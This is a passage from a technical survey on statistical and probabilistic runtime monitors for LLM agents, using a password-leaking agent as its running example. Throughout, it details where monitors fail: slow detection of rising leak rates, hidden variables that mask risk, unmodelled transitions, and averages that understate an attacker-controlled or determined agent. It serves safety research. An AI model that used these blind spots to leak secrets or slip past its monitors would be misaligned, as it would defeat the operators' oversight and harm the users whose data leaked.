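The best of these settings depends on the agent. A short memory suits an agent that changes often, while a long one suits an agent that rarely changes and has a leak rate close to the limit. The operator usually doesn't know in advance which kind of agent they have.

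### Interval change-point detection

Zhao and colleagues try to avoid fixing in advance how much past data to use. Their method keeps all observations while the data look stable. When the data no longer fit, it estimates when the change happened and starts again from there.

It begins with a version of KAMI's estimator that uses ranges for the initial guess p₀ and its weight n₀. In the main experiments, these ranges were 0.2 to 0.4 for p₀ and 10 to 300 for n₀. The estimator returns the lowest and highest values that the formula gives over these ranges. The interval between them narrows as data accumulate, as long as the observed frequency stays between 0.2 and 0.4.

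If the frequency leaves that range, the interval widens, because the guess now conflicts with the data, so the estimate depends more on the guess's weight. After 1,000 observations, a frequency of 0.40 gives an interval from 0.354 to 0.400, and a frequency of 0.45 gives one from 0.392 to 0.450. The widening triggers a search for when the change happened. The monitor can compute the width with a short formula, so checking for the trigger takes almost no computation.

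For every point at which the change might have occurred, the search calculates how likely the observations are if the probability had one value before that point and another after it, with each value set to the observed frequency. Random sampling then draws likely dates from the resulting distribution, and their average is the estimated date of the change. The observations after that date supply new ranges for the guess and its weight, and the method recalculates all estimates made after the change.

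Zhao and colleagues tested this on simulated sequences of transitions from a single state, including these:

| True probability | Change began at observation | Detected at | Estimated start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, then 0.7 | 500 | 690 | 504 |
| 0.3, then 0.7 | 100 | 131 | 93 |
| 0.3, then 0.5 | 500 | 976 | 492 |
| 0.3, then 0.4 | 500 | not detected | – |
| 0.3, then 0.7, back to 0.3 after 100 observations | 500 | not detected | – |
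| 0.3, rising gradually to 0.7 by observation 900 | 500 | 1,003 | 651 |
| 0.3 throughout | – | no false alarm | – |

The method dated sudden changes accurately once it had noticed them, and the search took less than a second in every case. Noticing them took much longer. The trigger depends on the frequency over the whole history, so it has the same weakness as the pooled estimate. If the probability changes from a to b after m observations, and the upper end of the initial range is u, the average frequency reaches u after roughly

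m · (u − a) / (b − u)

further observations. This gives 167, 33 and 500 for the first three rows, close to the delays of 190, 31 and 476 in the experiments. In the fourth row, b equals u, so the average never gets there.

The delay grows in proportion to m, so a monitor with a long, uneventful history reacts most slowly. For the password agent, with an initial range of 0.05 to 0.15, the monitor would take about 1,000 steps to detect the change from 0.1 to 0.2.

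Zhao and colleagues made the method more sensitive. With a window of the last 500 observations, it detected the change from 0.3 to 0.4 at observation 924. With a narrower initial range, from 0.25 to 0.35, it detected the start of the brief change but missed the return to normal. When they combined a window with a narrower range, the method raised four false alarms on the sequence that never changed. An agent monitor would run one such detector for every transition it tracks, so false alarms would add up quickly.

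Knowing when a change happened is useful in itself. Zhao and colleagues also simulated an underwater vehicle on a survey, with a sensor whose rate fell from six readings per second to two after 300 seconds. The method detected the drop at 358 seconds and estimated that it had happened at 299 seconds. The vehicle could then switch to another sensor and return to the stretch it had surveyed with too few readings. Similarly, the operator of the password agent could review every run since the estimated time of the change and replace any passwords that had leaked.

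### Rare violations

The delays are worst for rare violations, because the evidence about a violation rate comes mainly from violations. To detect a doubling of the leak rate nine times out of ten, with a 5% chance of a false alarm in a single test, a monitor needs about 100 steps from Holding if the rate rises from 0.1 to 0.2, but about 12,000 if it rises from 0.001 to 0.002. At 100 runs a day, with an average of one such step per run, 12,000 steps take about four months. In both cases, the agent leaks roughly 20 secrets before the monitor can reliably detect the change.

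Windows and ageing make this worse. At a leak rate of 0.002, 82% of 100-step windows contain no leaks. A window long enough to contain several leaks would also contain months of old behaviour.

In *Bayesian learning for the robust verification of autonomous robots*, Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues learn ranges for the rates of both regular events and singular ones, such as catastrophic failures. A range can show that an event may be fairly likely even though nobody has observed it, but it can't reveal a change in the rate of an event that hasn't occurred.

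A monitor can react faster by watching common transitions that come before a violation. For example, a new prompt might make the agent read secrets twice as often, raising the probability of moving from Clean to Holding from 0.2 to 0.4. The monitor can detect this change by the same standard after about 40 steps from Clean, even if no secret has leaked. Watching these transitions doesn't help if the agent reads secrets as often as before but has become careless with them.

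Koohestani and colleagues' anomaly detector, TriCEGAR, also works without observed violations. At fixed checkpoints, such as every ten steps, it computes the log probability of the current run under the learned model and compares it with earlier runs of at least that length. It issues a warning if the value is too far below their average. The calculation includes the probability of each outcome given the action but not the probability that the agent would choose that action, so it is better suited to detecting a tool that has started to fail than an agent that has started to choose different tools.

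Large changes in the order of activities are easier to detect than small omissions. Cho and colleagues replayed traces from one dataset on the automaton learned from another, and separated foreign traces from familiar ones perfectly in every pairing. When they deleted a single activity from a trace, the automaton rejected between 61% and 98% of the altered traces, depending on the dataset. An agent that begins to skip a confirmation step would produce this kind of trace.

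### Moving to another language model

If agents behaved much the same whichever language model they used, a monitor could keep working without new data after a change of model. Cho and colleagues tested this with traces from GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customer requests for an airline, a shop and a telecom company.

They measured replay fitness, the average share of a trace that an automaton can follow before it meets a transition it doesn't have. An automaton built from the traces of all four models replayed each of them with a fitness of 1.000. This is less surprising than it sounds, because the automaton had already seen traces from every model. The better test is to build it from one model and replay another:

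| Task | Fitness on another model | Failure prediction, same model (AUROC) | Failure prediction, another model (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 0.962 | 0.926 | 0.773 |
| Retail | 0.972 | 0.749 | 0.681 |
| Telecom | 0.990 | 0.956 | 0.905 |

The models use the tools in similar sequences. Cho and colleagues suggest that the tools, tasks and prompts shape this structure more than the language model does, and write that the models differ "only in transition probabilities".

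For a safety monitor, though, the transition probabilities matter most. Suppose two password agents each stay in Holding with probability 0.5 at each step. One leaks with probability 0.01 and finishes with probability 0.49, while the other leaks or finishes with probability 0.25 each. Both agents have the same states and transitions, so either one's automaton would replay the other's traces perfectly, but the first agent leaks 2% of the secrets it reads and the second leaks 50%.

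The results for failure prediction support this concern. When Cho and colleagues applied a classifier trained on one model to another, the average AUROC fell from 0.877 to 0.786. For the worst pair it was 0.54, barely better than chance. These figures concern failed tasks, not unsafe actions, so they are weak evidence of how well leak probabilities would transfer.

Dhodapkar and Pishori compared violation rates directly. They ran Claude Haiku on 20 of their scenarios, which gave 19 traces, and compared these with 182 traces of Claude Sonnet on the same scenarios:

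| | Haiku | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Violations in data handling | 60% | 60% |
| Violations in research and communication | 100% | 100% |
| Violations in system administration | 0% | 2% |
| Violations in code debugging | 0% | 5% |
| Probability of moving from mild to violated | 11.6% | 11.9% |

The match is close, but Haiku's 60% must come from three runs out of five, which gives a 95% interval of about 23% to 88%. The 19 traces contain only about 125 steps, so the 11.6% has a margin of error of at least five percentage points. Dhodapkar and Pishori call the sample too small for statistical significance. The two models also come from the same company, and the tool-based labels can't show whether one of them edits its messages more carefully.

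An operator who switches models can therefore reasonably start with the same states and possible transitions, but should re-estimate the probabilities.

### Which agent monitors update

Koohestani's AgentGuard updates its model while the agent works, but it doesn't use a window or ageing, so it would react to a change as slowly as the pooled estimate above. Koohestani mentions learning algorithms for environments where the model may drift, but the prototype doesn't use one. Adding ageing would take little work, since the learner would only need to shrink its old counts slightly at each update.

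TriCEGAR periodically rebuilds its model from a log that only grows. Rebuilding can change the abstract states as well as the probabilities, which is useful if the agent gets a new tool or starts to behave differently in situations that the old states had merged. But old traces keep their full weight here too. Anomaly detection also has a specific risk, because once enough unusual runs have entered the log, the monitor treats them as normal and stops warning about them.

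ProbGuard and the monitor by Dhodapkar and Pishori both keep their original Markov chains until someone replaces them. Neither system has a published test in which the agent changes partway through.

Online updating also becomes harder once the monitor starts to intervene, because the log no longer shows how the stopped runs would have ended. If the monitor stops every run as soon as the agent reads a secret, the log gains no new steps from Holding, and the leak estimate stays the same even if the agent improves. If it stops only the runs that look riskier, the remaining runs leak less often, so the estimate falls even though the agent is no safer. The operator could correct for this by letting a random sample of the stopped runs continue in a sandbox, where a leak does no harm, and giving their outcomes extra weight in the counts to represent all the stopped runs.

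## What can be guaranteed when the model is wrong

However often an operator updates the model, some of its probabilities will be wrong while the monitor is using them. A guarantee therefore needs an assumption about how they are wrong. Suppose the chain gives the password agent a leak rate of 0.1 per step from Holding. This number can mislead the monitor in three ways:

- The designer had too few samples. If the 0.1 comes from 2 leaks in 20 steps, a 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 1% to 32%. More traces of the same kind would narrow it.
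- The probability has changed. The rate was 0.1 when the designer collected the traces, but a new prompt has since doubled it. More of the old traces wouldn't help, so the operator needs new ones.
- The state omits something relevant. Suppose the agent leaks the passwords of test accounts at a rate of 0.01 and those of customers at 0.19, but Holding covers both. If both kinds are equally common, 0.1 is the right average and the wrong rate for every single run. More traces only make the average more precise.

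Weyns and colleagues classify uncertainty partly by its location in a model. In their terms, the first two errors are in the model's inputs and a missing variable is an error in its structure. They add that sources of uncertainty rarely occur alone and that their effects often compound. An operator who sees more leaks than the model predicted can't tell from the number of leaks which error is responsible.

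A PAC guarantee covers only the sampling error. Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, write that such guarantees "lose all meaning" when the underlying distribution changes. Wang, Wei and colleagues state that ProbGuard's PAC analysis doesn't cover errors from an inadequate abstraction. (If a classifier assigns the states, its mistakes add a further error, which needs a bound of its own.)

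### Interval Markov models

An interval Markov model gives each uncertain transition a range of probabilities instead of a single value. It represents every Markov chain with probabilities inside those ranges, and the model checker computes the lowest and highest risk among those chains.

Suppose the designer knows only that the leak rate from Holding is between 0.05 and 0.2, and that the agent stays in Holding with probability 0.5. The agent finishes with the remaining probability, between 0.3 and 0.45. The eventual leak probability from Holding is the leak rate divided by 0.5, so it lies between 0.10 and 0.40. Half of all runs reach Holding, so the eventual leak probability from Clean lies between 0.05 and 0.20.

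Comparing this range with a safety threshold can give three results instead of two. Starting from Clean, the agent meets a threshold of 0.75 because its probability of staying safe is at least 0.80. It fails a threshold of 0.97 because that probability is at most 0.95. A threshold of 0.85 falls within the range, so the result is undecided, and a cautious monitor would treat the agent as unsafe.

In general, the checker can't set every probability to one end of its range, because the probabilities out of a state must add up to 1. Suppose the ranges for Holding are 0.45 to 0.55 for staying, 0.05 to 0.20 for leaking and 0.30 to 0.45 for finishing. To find the worst case, the checker first gives each transition its lower limit, for a total of 0.80. It then distributes the remaining 0.20, starting with the transition to the most dangerous state. Leaking gets 0.15, which brings it to its upper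 limit, and staying gets the last 0.05. The result is 0.20 for leaking, 0.50 for staying and 0.30 for finishing, so the worst-case leak probability is again 0.40. In a larger model, the checker repeats this calculation for all states until the risks settle.

The ranges can come from data. Suilen and colleagues set the limits equally far above and below the estimate, using the Chernoff–Hoeffding bound that also gives the number of runs in statistical model checking. With an observed leak rate of 0.1 and 95% confidence, 100 steps from Holding give a range from 0 to 0.24, 1,000 steps give 0.057 to 0.143, and 10,000 give 0.086 to 0.114. In this chain the eventual leak probability from Clean equals the leak rate, so the designer needs about 1,000 steps to show that the agent meets the threshold of 0.85. To cover several uncertain transitions at once, the designer must divide the permitted 5% chance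 of error among them, which widens the ranges.

A worst-case check can also cover changed probabilities and missing variables, provided the ranges are wide enough. The checker may pick different probabilities at every step, so its result still holds if the leak rate varies within its range during a run or depends on something the state omits. In the earlier example, the agent leaked in 20 of 100 steps just after reading a secret but in only 5 of 100 later steps, so a range from 0.05 to 0.2 covers both rates.

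A range estimated from the pooled steps may not include both true rates. With ten times as many steps in the same proportions, the pooled rate is 0.125 and Hoeffding's range runs from 0.095 to 0.155, which excludes both. The extra data make the guarantee worse because they narrow the range around the pooled rate. To cover a missing variable, the designer has to set the range by judgement or estimate it separately for different groups of steps.

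Probability ranges don't help if the model lacks a transition altogether. Suilen and colleagues assume that the designer knows which transitions are possible, so the check wouldn't cover an unforeseen leak directly from the Clean state.

### Intervals that follow a changing system

Suilen and colleagues' own method gives up the PAC guarantee so that it can adapt. It uses the same kind of estimator as interval change-point detection, with intervals that can widen when new data contradict them. For systems that may change, the method caps the weight of past data, which has much the same effect as ageing. Suppose past data count for at most 100 observations and the monitor updates in batches of 100 steps. If the leak rate rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the monitor's estimate reaches about 0.15 after the first batch and 0.175 after the second.

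The experiments covered standard decision problems, including aircraft collision avoidance, a slippery grid and a betting game, and each was repeated 100 times. The aim was to find the policy with the best worst-case result. The method was the first to find an optimal policy in every environment. When single estimates were used instead of ranges, the predicted performance was sometimes better than the true performance, which is the dangerous kind of error for a safety claim. Predictions from ranges were usually, but not always, cautious.

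In another test, the system had to move along a chain of 30 states. It could choose among three actions, which advanced it with probability 0.95, 0.05 or 0.5 and otherwise sent it back to the start. Suilen and colleagues swapped the probabilities after 100 to 100,000 runs, making the best action the wrong one. Only the adaptive intervals led to the best policy both before and after the change, and a lower cap made them adapt faster. The researchers left the PAC intervals out of this test because the guarantee no longer applied.

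These experiments concern choosing good actions, which requires only ranking the better action higher. A safety monitor needs the intervals to contain the true probabilities, and they may not for some time after a sudden change. Suilen and colleagues point out that the method corrects such intervals later, but the monitor has to make decisions in the meantime.

AgentGuard, ProbGuard and Dhodapkar and Pishori's monitor all use single estimates. Adding ranges would take little computation for models of their size.

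### A bound for a fixed number of steps

Suppose the operator doesn't know which probabilities have changed, only that none has changed much. The total variation distance between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. When the leak rate from Holding rises from 0.1 to 0.2 and the finish rate falls from 0.4 to 0.3, the distance is (0.1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.1.

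Let e be the largest such distance for any state. Now imagine the model and the true chain running side by side from the same state. If their next-state distributions differ by at most e, we can draw the two moves together so that they agree with probability at least 1 − e. If they agree, both chains are again in the same state, and we can repeat the argument. The two runs are therefore identical for h steps with probability at least (1 − e)^h. Any event that depends only on those steps then happens in both runs or in neither, so its probability in the model differs from its true probability by at most

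1 − (1 − e)^h

The bound holds even if the true agent isn't Markov, as long as its next-state probabilities after every possible history are within e of the model's. Baheri and Wei's correction for an imperfect Markov assumption gives nearly the same bound. When their η equals 2e, the correction adds e for every step, which makes their bound slightly looser.

The table compares the bound with the actual change in the leak probability from Clean when the leak rate doubles:

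| Steps | Bound with e = 0.1 | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.271 | 0.042 |
| 10 | 0.651 | 0.097 |
| 20 | 0.878 | 0.100 |
| 50 | 0.995 | 0.100 |

Over three steps the bound is more than six times the actual change, and over fifty steps it gives almost no information. It allows for an error of 0.1 in every state at every step, including Finished, where nothing more can happen. It also assumes the worst outcome after the first disagreement, although an agent that stays in Holding instead of finishing may still never leak.

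An operator who knows that only the Holding probabilities have changed can get a much tighter bound by counting only the steps the agent takes from Holding. Starting from Clean, the agent is in Holding with probability 0 at the first step, 0.2 at the second and 0.22 at the third. Multiplying the sum by 0.1 gives a bound of 0.042, which equals the actual change. Over a whole run, the agent takes one step from Holding on average, so the bound is 0.10 however many steps we allow. This also equals the actual change.

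For an agent that never stops, the model's error can be as large as the general bound allows. Suppose the model describes an agent that never leaks, while the true agent leaks with probability 0.01 at every step. The true probability of a leak within h steps is 1 − 0.99^h, which is 63% for 100 steps and 99% for 500. The model's error equals this probability, which is also the general bound, so no tighter bound can hold for all chains. A designer can therefore get useful guarantees only for short horizons, for runs that end, or for errors confined to states that the agent rarely visits.

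### How sensitive a result is to small errors

Su and Rosenblum (2013), in *Asymptotic Bounds for Quantitative Verification of Perturbed Probabilistic Systems*, measure how much a particular result depends on each set of probabilities. If a row of the transition table changes by Δ, the sum of the absolute differences, then the checked probability p becomes approximately

p ± κ · Δ

where κ is the condition number for that row and that property. (Bazille and colleagues' conditioning number is a different quantity, which covers all targets at once.)

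For the Holding row, κ is half the expected number of steps from Holding, multiplied by the difference in risk between its most and least dangerous next states. Starting from Clean, κ is ½ × 1 × (1 − 0) = 0.5. When the leak rate doubles, Δ is 0.2, which correctly gives a change of 0.10 in the leak probability. For the slow version of Holding, κ is 250, which is why an error of one in ten thousand mattered so much there.

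Su, Feng and colleagues show in *Asymptotic Perturbation Bounds for Probabilistic Model Checking with Empirically Determined Probability Parameters* that an operator can also use the condition number in reverse, to calculate the permitted change in the model's parameters from the margin. The password agent meets a threshold of 0.85 as long as its leak probability from Clean stays at or below 0.15, which leaves a margin of 0.05. Dividing by κ gives a permitted Δ of 0.1, so the leak rate may rise from 0.1 to 0.15 before the verdict changes. The operator then knows how small a change the drift detector has to find.

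Su and colleagues tested their estimates on a protocol that lets a new device choose its own network address. The device picks an address at random and sends up to four messages to check whether another device already uses it. If all four messages or their replies get lost, two devices end up with the same address. With a loss rate of 0.1, the chance of such a collision was about 186 in a million. The table shows how it changed with the loss rate, in millionths:

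| Loss rate | Actual change | Linear estimate | Quadratic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.095 | −36.7 | −40.0 | −35.7 |
| 0.101 | +8.1 | +8.0 | +8.2 |
| 0.105 | +43.5 | +40.0 | +44.2 |

A loss rate only 5% higher than assumed raised the collision probability by 23.4%. A linear estimate of this increase uses only the condition number, while a quadratic estimate adds a correction for curvature. Both were close, but at a loss rate of 0.105 the actual increase exceeded the linear estimate, so that estimate is not a true bound. Both estimates are exact only in the limit of very small changes, so they are better for finding which probabilities the result is sensitive to than for certifying an agent.

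They also require impossible transitions to remain impossible. Su and colleagues argue that this restriction matters little in practice. Their argument is reasonable for a network protocol with a fixed design, but harder to defend for an agent that may find a new way to send data.

### Events that haven't happened yet

Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues' method for autonomous robots reduces the influence of the prior on estimates for events that nobody has observed. The designer states only a few confidence limits, such as "I am 90% sure that the rate is below 0.01 per hour", instead of a complete prior distribution. Safety engineers already make such statements. For instance, the standard IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into levels by their probability of failure.

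If the true rate is λ per hour, the chance of seeing no event in t hours is e^(−λt). Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues consider every prior that agrees with the designer's limits, update each one on the event-free hours, and prove formulas for the lowest and highest resulting estimates.

Suppose the designer is 90% sure that the password agent leaks less than 0.01 times per hour spent holding a secret, and certain that it leaks less than once per hour. Before any observation, the highest possible estimate is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.109 leaks per hour. After 100 hours without a leak, it falls to about 0.0104. After 1,000 hours, it is still slightly above 0.01. Further observation can't bring it below 0.01, because the designer hasn't said how the 90% is distributed below that value, and all of it might lie at 0.01.

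To lower the limit, the designer has to assume more about the rate in advance. If they are also 50% sure that the rate is below 0.001, the highest estimate after 1,000 hours falls to about 0.0012. So a long safe record supports a low risk estimate only if the designer had already assigned some probability to low rates.

The estimates go into an interval Markov model with rates per unit of time, and the checker returns a range for quantities such as the probability that a mission succeeds. Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues applied this method to an underwater robot that inspects and repairs offshore structures. For more frequent events, they use ranges of ordinary priors, so the same model can include both kinds of event.

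The formulas bound the average rate under the designer's updated beliefs, so the true rate can still be higher. They also assume that the rate is constant.

### Conformal prediction under a bounded shift

Conformal prediction measures a predictor's errors on recorded runs and adds a safety margin large enough to cover most of them. It works with any predictor and does not need transition probabilities. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) adapts the method to systems that behave differently in operation than in the simulator.

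One of their examples is a simulated F-16 that must stay at a height of at least 60 feet. A flight's score is its lowest height minus 60 feet, so it is negative if the aircraft drops below the limit. A neural network trained on 500 flights observes each flight up to time 100 and predicts the next five time steps. The designer then takes 2,000 other flights, calculates how far the network overestimated each score, and sorts these errors from smallest to largest.

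If the permitted failure rate δ is 0.2 and nothing has changed since calibration, the margin is the 1,601st smallest error, or roughly the 80th percentile. In a new flight, the monitor subtracts this margin from the predicted score. There is at least an 80% probability that the true score is no lower than the result. If the result is positive, the monitor reports the flight as safe.

To allow for a change, the designer assumes that the new distribution of flights is within a total variation distance ε of the old one. The percentile then rises from 1 − δ to about 1 − δ + ε. Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues increased the standard deviation of the random variations in height from 3 feet to 3.5 and estimated the resulting ε as 0.142. The margin therefore became the 1,885th smallest error, near the 94th percentile. In 50 repetitions with 100 test flights each, the direct method reached the target of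 80% only with this correction. A second version calculates a margin for each part of the rule, so an operator can see which part is at risk. It was conservative enough to reach the target without the correction.

The percentile can't exceed 100%, so the guarantee disappears once ε is as large as δ. The number of calibration runs needed rises sharply before that. With δ = 0.01, the method needs at least 99 runs if nothing changes, 199 if ε is 0.005, and 999 if ε is 0.009. Small physical changes can be enough to make ε as large as δ. In another experiment, a robot arm picked up a box from a random position in a 20-centimetre square, and the test moved this square by one centimetre along both axes. The two squares overlap in about 90% of their area, so the starting positions alone differ by a distance of 0.0975. The guarantee depends on the shift in the scores, which may be smaller.

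For the password agent, doubling the leak rate changes the distribution of whole runs by exactly 0.1. A designer who has to allow for a shift of that size in the scores cannot give a guarantee at 90% confidence or higher.

The operator also has to know ε. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, extended the method to swarms of drones and to rules about the distances and connections between them. They acknowledge that ε is often not known in advance and describe it as a setting the designer can use to make the monitor more robust. To validate the method, they estimated ε by comparing training runs with runs from the changed system. An operator with that many new runs could recalibrate the monitor instead.

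Conformal prediction has one clear advantage over the other methods in that it needs no Markov assumption. If the predictor ignores something important, its errors on the calibration runs are larger, so the margin grows. However, the guarantee is an average over runs. At 90% confidence, the prediction could fail on every customer-support run if these made up a tenth of the total. The guarantee also applies only to a prediction at one chosen time. A monitor that makes 20 predictions in a run, each with 95% confidence, has no guarantee that all of them are correct.

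### Why a missing variable stays hidden

Consider again the agent that leaks test passwords at a rate of 0.01 and customers' passwords at 0.19. Suppose it stays in Holding with probability 0.5 in both cases. It then eventually leaks 2% of the test passwords it reads and 38% of the customers' passwords. If both kinds are equally common, the probability that it stays for k more steps and then leaks is

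½ · 0.5^k · 0.01 + ½ · 0.5^k · 0.19 = 0.5^k · 0.1

The probability of leaking is the same as in the original chain, which has a single leak rate of 0.1, and so are the probabilities of finishing. The two agents therefore produce the same abstract traces equally often, and no method that uses only these traces can tell them apart, even if it compares models with longer memories or looks for drift. With 100,000 steps from Holding, Hoeffding's range puts the eventual leak probability between 19% and 21%, but the true risk of a run is either 2% or 38%. At a safety threshold of 0.7, the monitor would let the agent continue with a customer's password, although the agent's true probability of staying safe is 0.62.

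The average is also wrong once one kind of password becomes more common, just as it is when the mix of tasks changes. A drift detector could flag the change in the leak rate but couldn't identify its cause.

The designer can find the missing variable only by suspecting it and splitting the visits to Holding by that variable, which requires the full logs. A range from 0.01 to 0.19 for the leak rate would also be valid, but the designer would need the same knowledge to choose it. None of the methods in the table can detect a missing variable from its own bound.

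| Method | Assumption | Guarantee that survives | Observation that would break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case check with PAC intervals | Fixed probabilities, a sufficient abstract state and a complete list of possible transitions | The risk lies in the computed range, at the chosen confidence | A transition missing from the list, or clearly different frequencies in old and new traces |
| Worst-case check with ranges set by the designer | The true probabilities stay within the ranges after every history | The risk lies in the computed range, even if the agent changes within those limits | A group of runs with a frequency clearly outside its range |
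| Adaptive intervals with a cap on past data | The same transitions are possible before and after a change | None at a fixed confidence, but the estimates move towards the new values | A new transition, or changes too frequent for the estimates to follow |
| Total variation bound | Every next-state distribution is within e of the model's | Any probability over h steps is wrong by at most 1 − (1 − e)^h | Recent frequencies in one state that differ from the model by clearly more than e |
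| Condition number | Changes are small and impossible transitions stay impossible | An approximate limit on the change in risk | A large change in one row, or a new transition |
| Partial prior beliefs | The rate is constant and the designer's confidence limits are sound | The average estimate lies in the computed range for every prior that fits the limits | Events far more frequent than the limits suggest, or a rate that changes over time |
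| Robust conformal prediction | Independent calibration runs and a shift of at most ε, with ε below δ | A prediction at a chosen time holds with probability at least 1 − δ, averaged over runs | Recent prediction errors with a distribution more than ε from that of the calibration errors |

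## Choice, hidden state and adversaries

A Markov chain treats an agent's decisions as random. A leak rate of 0.1 from the Holding state means that 10 in 100 recorded steps from that state ended in a leak, whatever the agent's reasons were. This average predicts leaks in a new run reasonably well if the agent decides as it did in the recorded runs, but poorly if an attacker has told the agent to send the password out.

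### Average choices and worst choices

Suppose the password agent has three options whenever it holds a secret. It can keep working and stay in Holding, close the task and move to Finished, or send an email. Half of its emails contain the secret, so sending one leads to Leaked with probability 0.5 and otherwise back to Holding. In the recorded runs, the agent kept working on 40% of steps, closed the task on 40% and sent an email on 20%. Combining these choices with their outcomes gives the original chain, with probabilities of 0.5 for staying, 0.1 for leaking and 0.4 for finishing.

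A Markov decision process leaves the choices open, so the model checker can compute the lowest and highest risk over all policies:

| What the agent does in Holding | Eventual leak probability |
|---|---|
| Always closes the task | 0 |
| Chooses as in the recorded runs | 0.20 |
| Always sends an email | 1 |

An agent that always sends an email leaks the secret with probability 0.5 at the first attempt and 0.875 within three, approaching 1 as it continues. The worst-case probability from Clean is also 1 if the agent may choose to read a secret. A monitor that relied on this worst case would stop every run at the first step, whatever the safety threshold.

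Making the email tool safer doesn't change this unless the number of steps is limited. If only one email in a hundred contained the secret, an agent that could send any number of emails would still leak it eventually. Within ten steps, the worst-case probability of a leak would be 9.6%, which is low enough to be useful.

One query that Koohestani suggests for the program-repair agent, `Pmax=? [ G !"write_fix" ]`, has the same problem. It computes the highest probability that the agent never writes a fix. In any model where the agent can keep reading code indefinitely, the result is 1, even if the agent nearly always writes a fix in practice.

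The average, by contrast, can understate the risk of a particular run. If an agent has read a secret and is certain to send it out, the chain still assigns a leak probability of 0.20, the same as for any other run in Holding. At a safety threshold of 0.7, the monitor lets the agent continue.

A designer can choose a middle option by limiting how far the agent's choices may differ from the recorded ones. If the agent sends an email on 10% to 40% of steps and stays in Holding with probability 0.5, its leak rate lies between 0.05 and 0.20. The interval Markov model gave a worst case of 0.40 for that range. These limits cover an agent that has become more careless, but not one that is determined to leak the secret.

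### TriCEGAR's bounds

TriCEGAR, the monitor that learns its abstract states from logs, models the choice of tool as open and the result of using it as random. Koohestani and colleagues describe the resulting upper and lower bounds as "conservative risk indicators". But their prototype computes only the highest probability of success and the lowest probability of failure, both of which assume the agent always makes the most favourable choice. If every run ends in either success or failure, the two results contain the same information, because an agent that can succeed at most 70% of the time must fail at least 30% of the time.

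The prototype's design allows a warning when the lowest failure probability exceeds a limit. In the password example, the lowest leak probability from the Holding state is 0 because the agent could always close the task, so the warning would come only after the leak. The lowest failure probability is more useful for recognising runs where no choice can prevent failure, such as a repair task that has nearly exhausted its budget.

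The relevant quantity for safety is the highest probability of failure, which Storm can compute from the same model with `Pmax=? [ F "failure" ]`. Even this probability wouldn't be a true worst case, because TriCEGAR treats transitions it has never observed as absent. If no recorded run has gone from reading a password to sending an email, the model contains no such path.

### Stochastic games

A worst-case calculation is more informative if it includes the operator's countermeasures. In a stochastic game, two players choose actions with random outcomes. The model checker computes the best result that one player can guarantee, whatever the other does.

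Suppose an agent is trying to email a secret, and a scanner catches such messages nine times out of ten. When the scanner catches one, the operator can either block the message and let the agent continue, or end the run. If the agent can keep trying, it will eventually get a message through with probability 1. If the operator ends the run at the first detection, the leak probability is at most 0.1. Solving the game shows that ending the run is the better response and leaves a risk of 0.1.

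Koohestani proposes adding stochastic games to AgentGuard through PRISM-games, an extension of PRISM, mainly to analyse systems of several agents. Neither the prototype nor the other agent monitors described so far include them. A game that treats the agent as the opponent assumes that the agent does everything it can to cause harm. This assumption is reasonable for an agent that an attacker controls, but it would make the monitor far too strict for ordinary runs.

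### Tracking a belief about the hidden state

Two runs can look the same to the monitor even when the agent is following different instructions in each. As Ferrando notes, a monitor can't access the full reasoning state of a language model and has to work with the model's outputs and a few internal signals. The monitor can still use the outputs to estimate the hidden state. This estimate, called a belief, gives a probability for each state the system might be in.

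After each observation z, the monitor updates its belief b with Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) ∝ P(z | s′) · Σₛ b(s) · P(s, s′)

The sum gives the probability of each possible next state under the old belief. Multiplying by P(z | s′) then gives more weight to states in which the observation z is likely, and rescaling makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose that 1% of runs are under an attacker's control from the start. An ordinary agent opens a file unrelated to its task on 5% of file accesses, while a controlled one does so on 50%. An ordinary run ends in a leak with probability 0.02 and a controlled run with probability 0.90. If the agent opens several unrelated files in a row, the monitor computes:

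| Unrelated files opened | Belief that the run is under an attacker's control | Leak probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| 1 | 9.2% | 10.1% |
| 2 | 50.3% | 46.2% |
| 3 | 91.0% | 82.1% |

A safety threshold of 0.7 allows a leak probability of at most 30%, so the monitor intervenes after the second file. If the chain did not account for the files, the calculated risk would stay at 2.9%.

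The method works only if the two kinds of run produce different observations. If both opened unrelated files equally often, the belief would stay at 1%. For the same reason, no analysis of the abstract traces could separate test passwords from customers' passwords.

### Belief tracking when the model includes choices

Belief tracking becomes harder if the model leaves some choices open, because each policy leads to a different belief. *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes* (Junges, Torfah and Seshia, 2021) studies this problem with the example of an aircraft about to land while a maintenance vehicle moves near the runway. The aircraft's sensor reports the vehicle's position with some error, and the model leaves some of the vehicle's movements open. The monitor has to compute the risk of landing from the sequence of sensor readings.

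They define the risk after a sequence of observations τ as

R(τ) = max_σ Σₛ Pr_σ(s | τ) · r(s)

where σ is a policy, Pr_σ(s | τ) is the belief under that policy and r(s) is the risk in state s, such as the probability of a crash within a given number of steps.

Forward filtering, the direct method, keeps a set of beliefs and updates all of them after each observation. The monitor needs only the corner points of this set, since the highest risk always occurs at one of them. But Junges and colleagues construct models with 2n + 1 states that produce 2ⁿ corner points, so a model with 61 states can have more than a billion. In general, the monitor can't safely discard any of them, because later observations may turn a harmless-looking belief into the most dangerous one. Rounding small probabilities down to zero can also cause arbitrarily large errors in the computed risk.

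Their alternative, called unrolling, converts the problem into an ordinary model-checking question:

1. Split the states so that each produces exactly one observation.
2. Make one copy of the model for each observation in the trace, so that a path moves from copy to copy as time passes.
3. Scale the risks to lie between 0 and 1. After the last observation, send each state to a "bad" end state with probability r(s) and to a "good" one otherwise.
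4. Send every path that contradicts an observation back to the start.
5. Compute the highest probability of reaching the bad end state.

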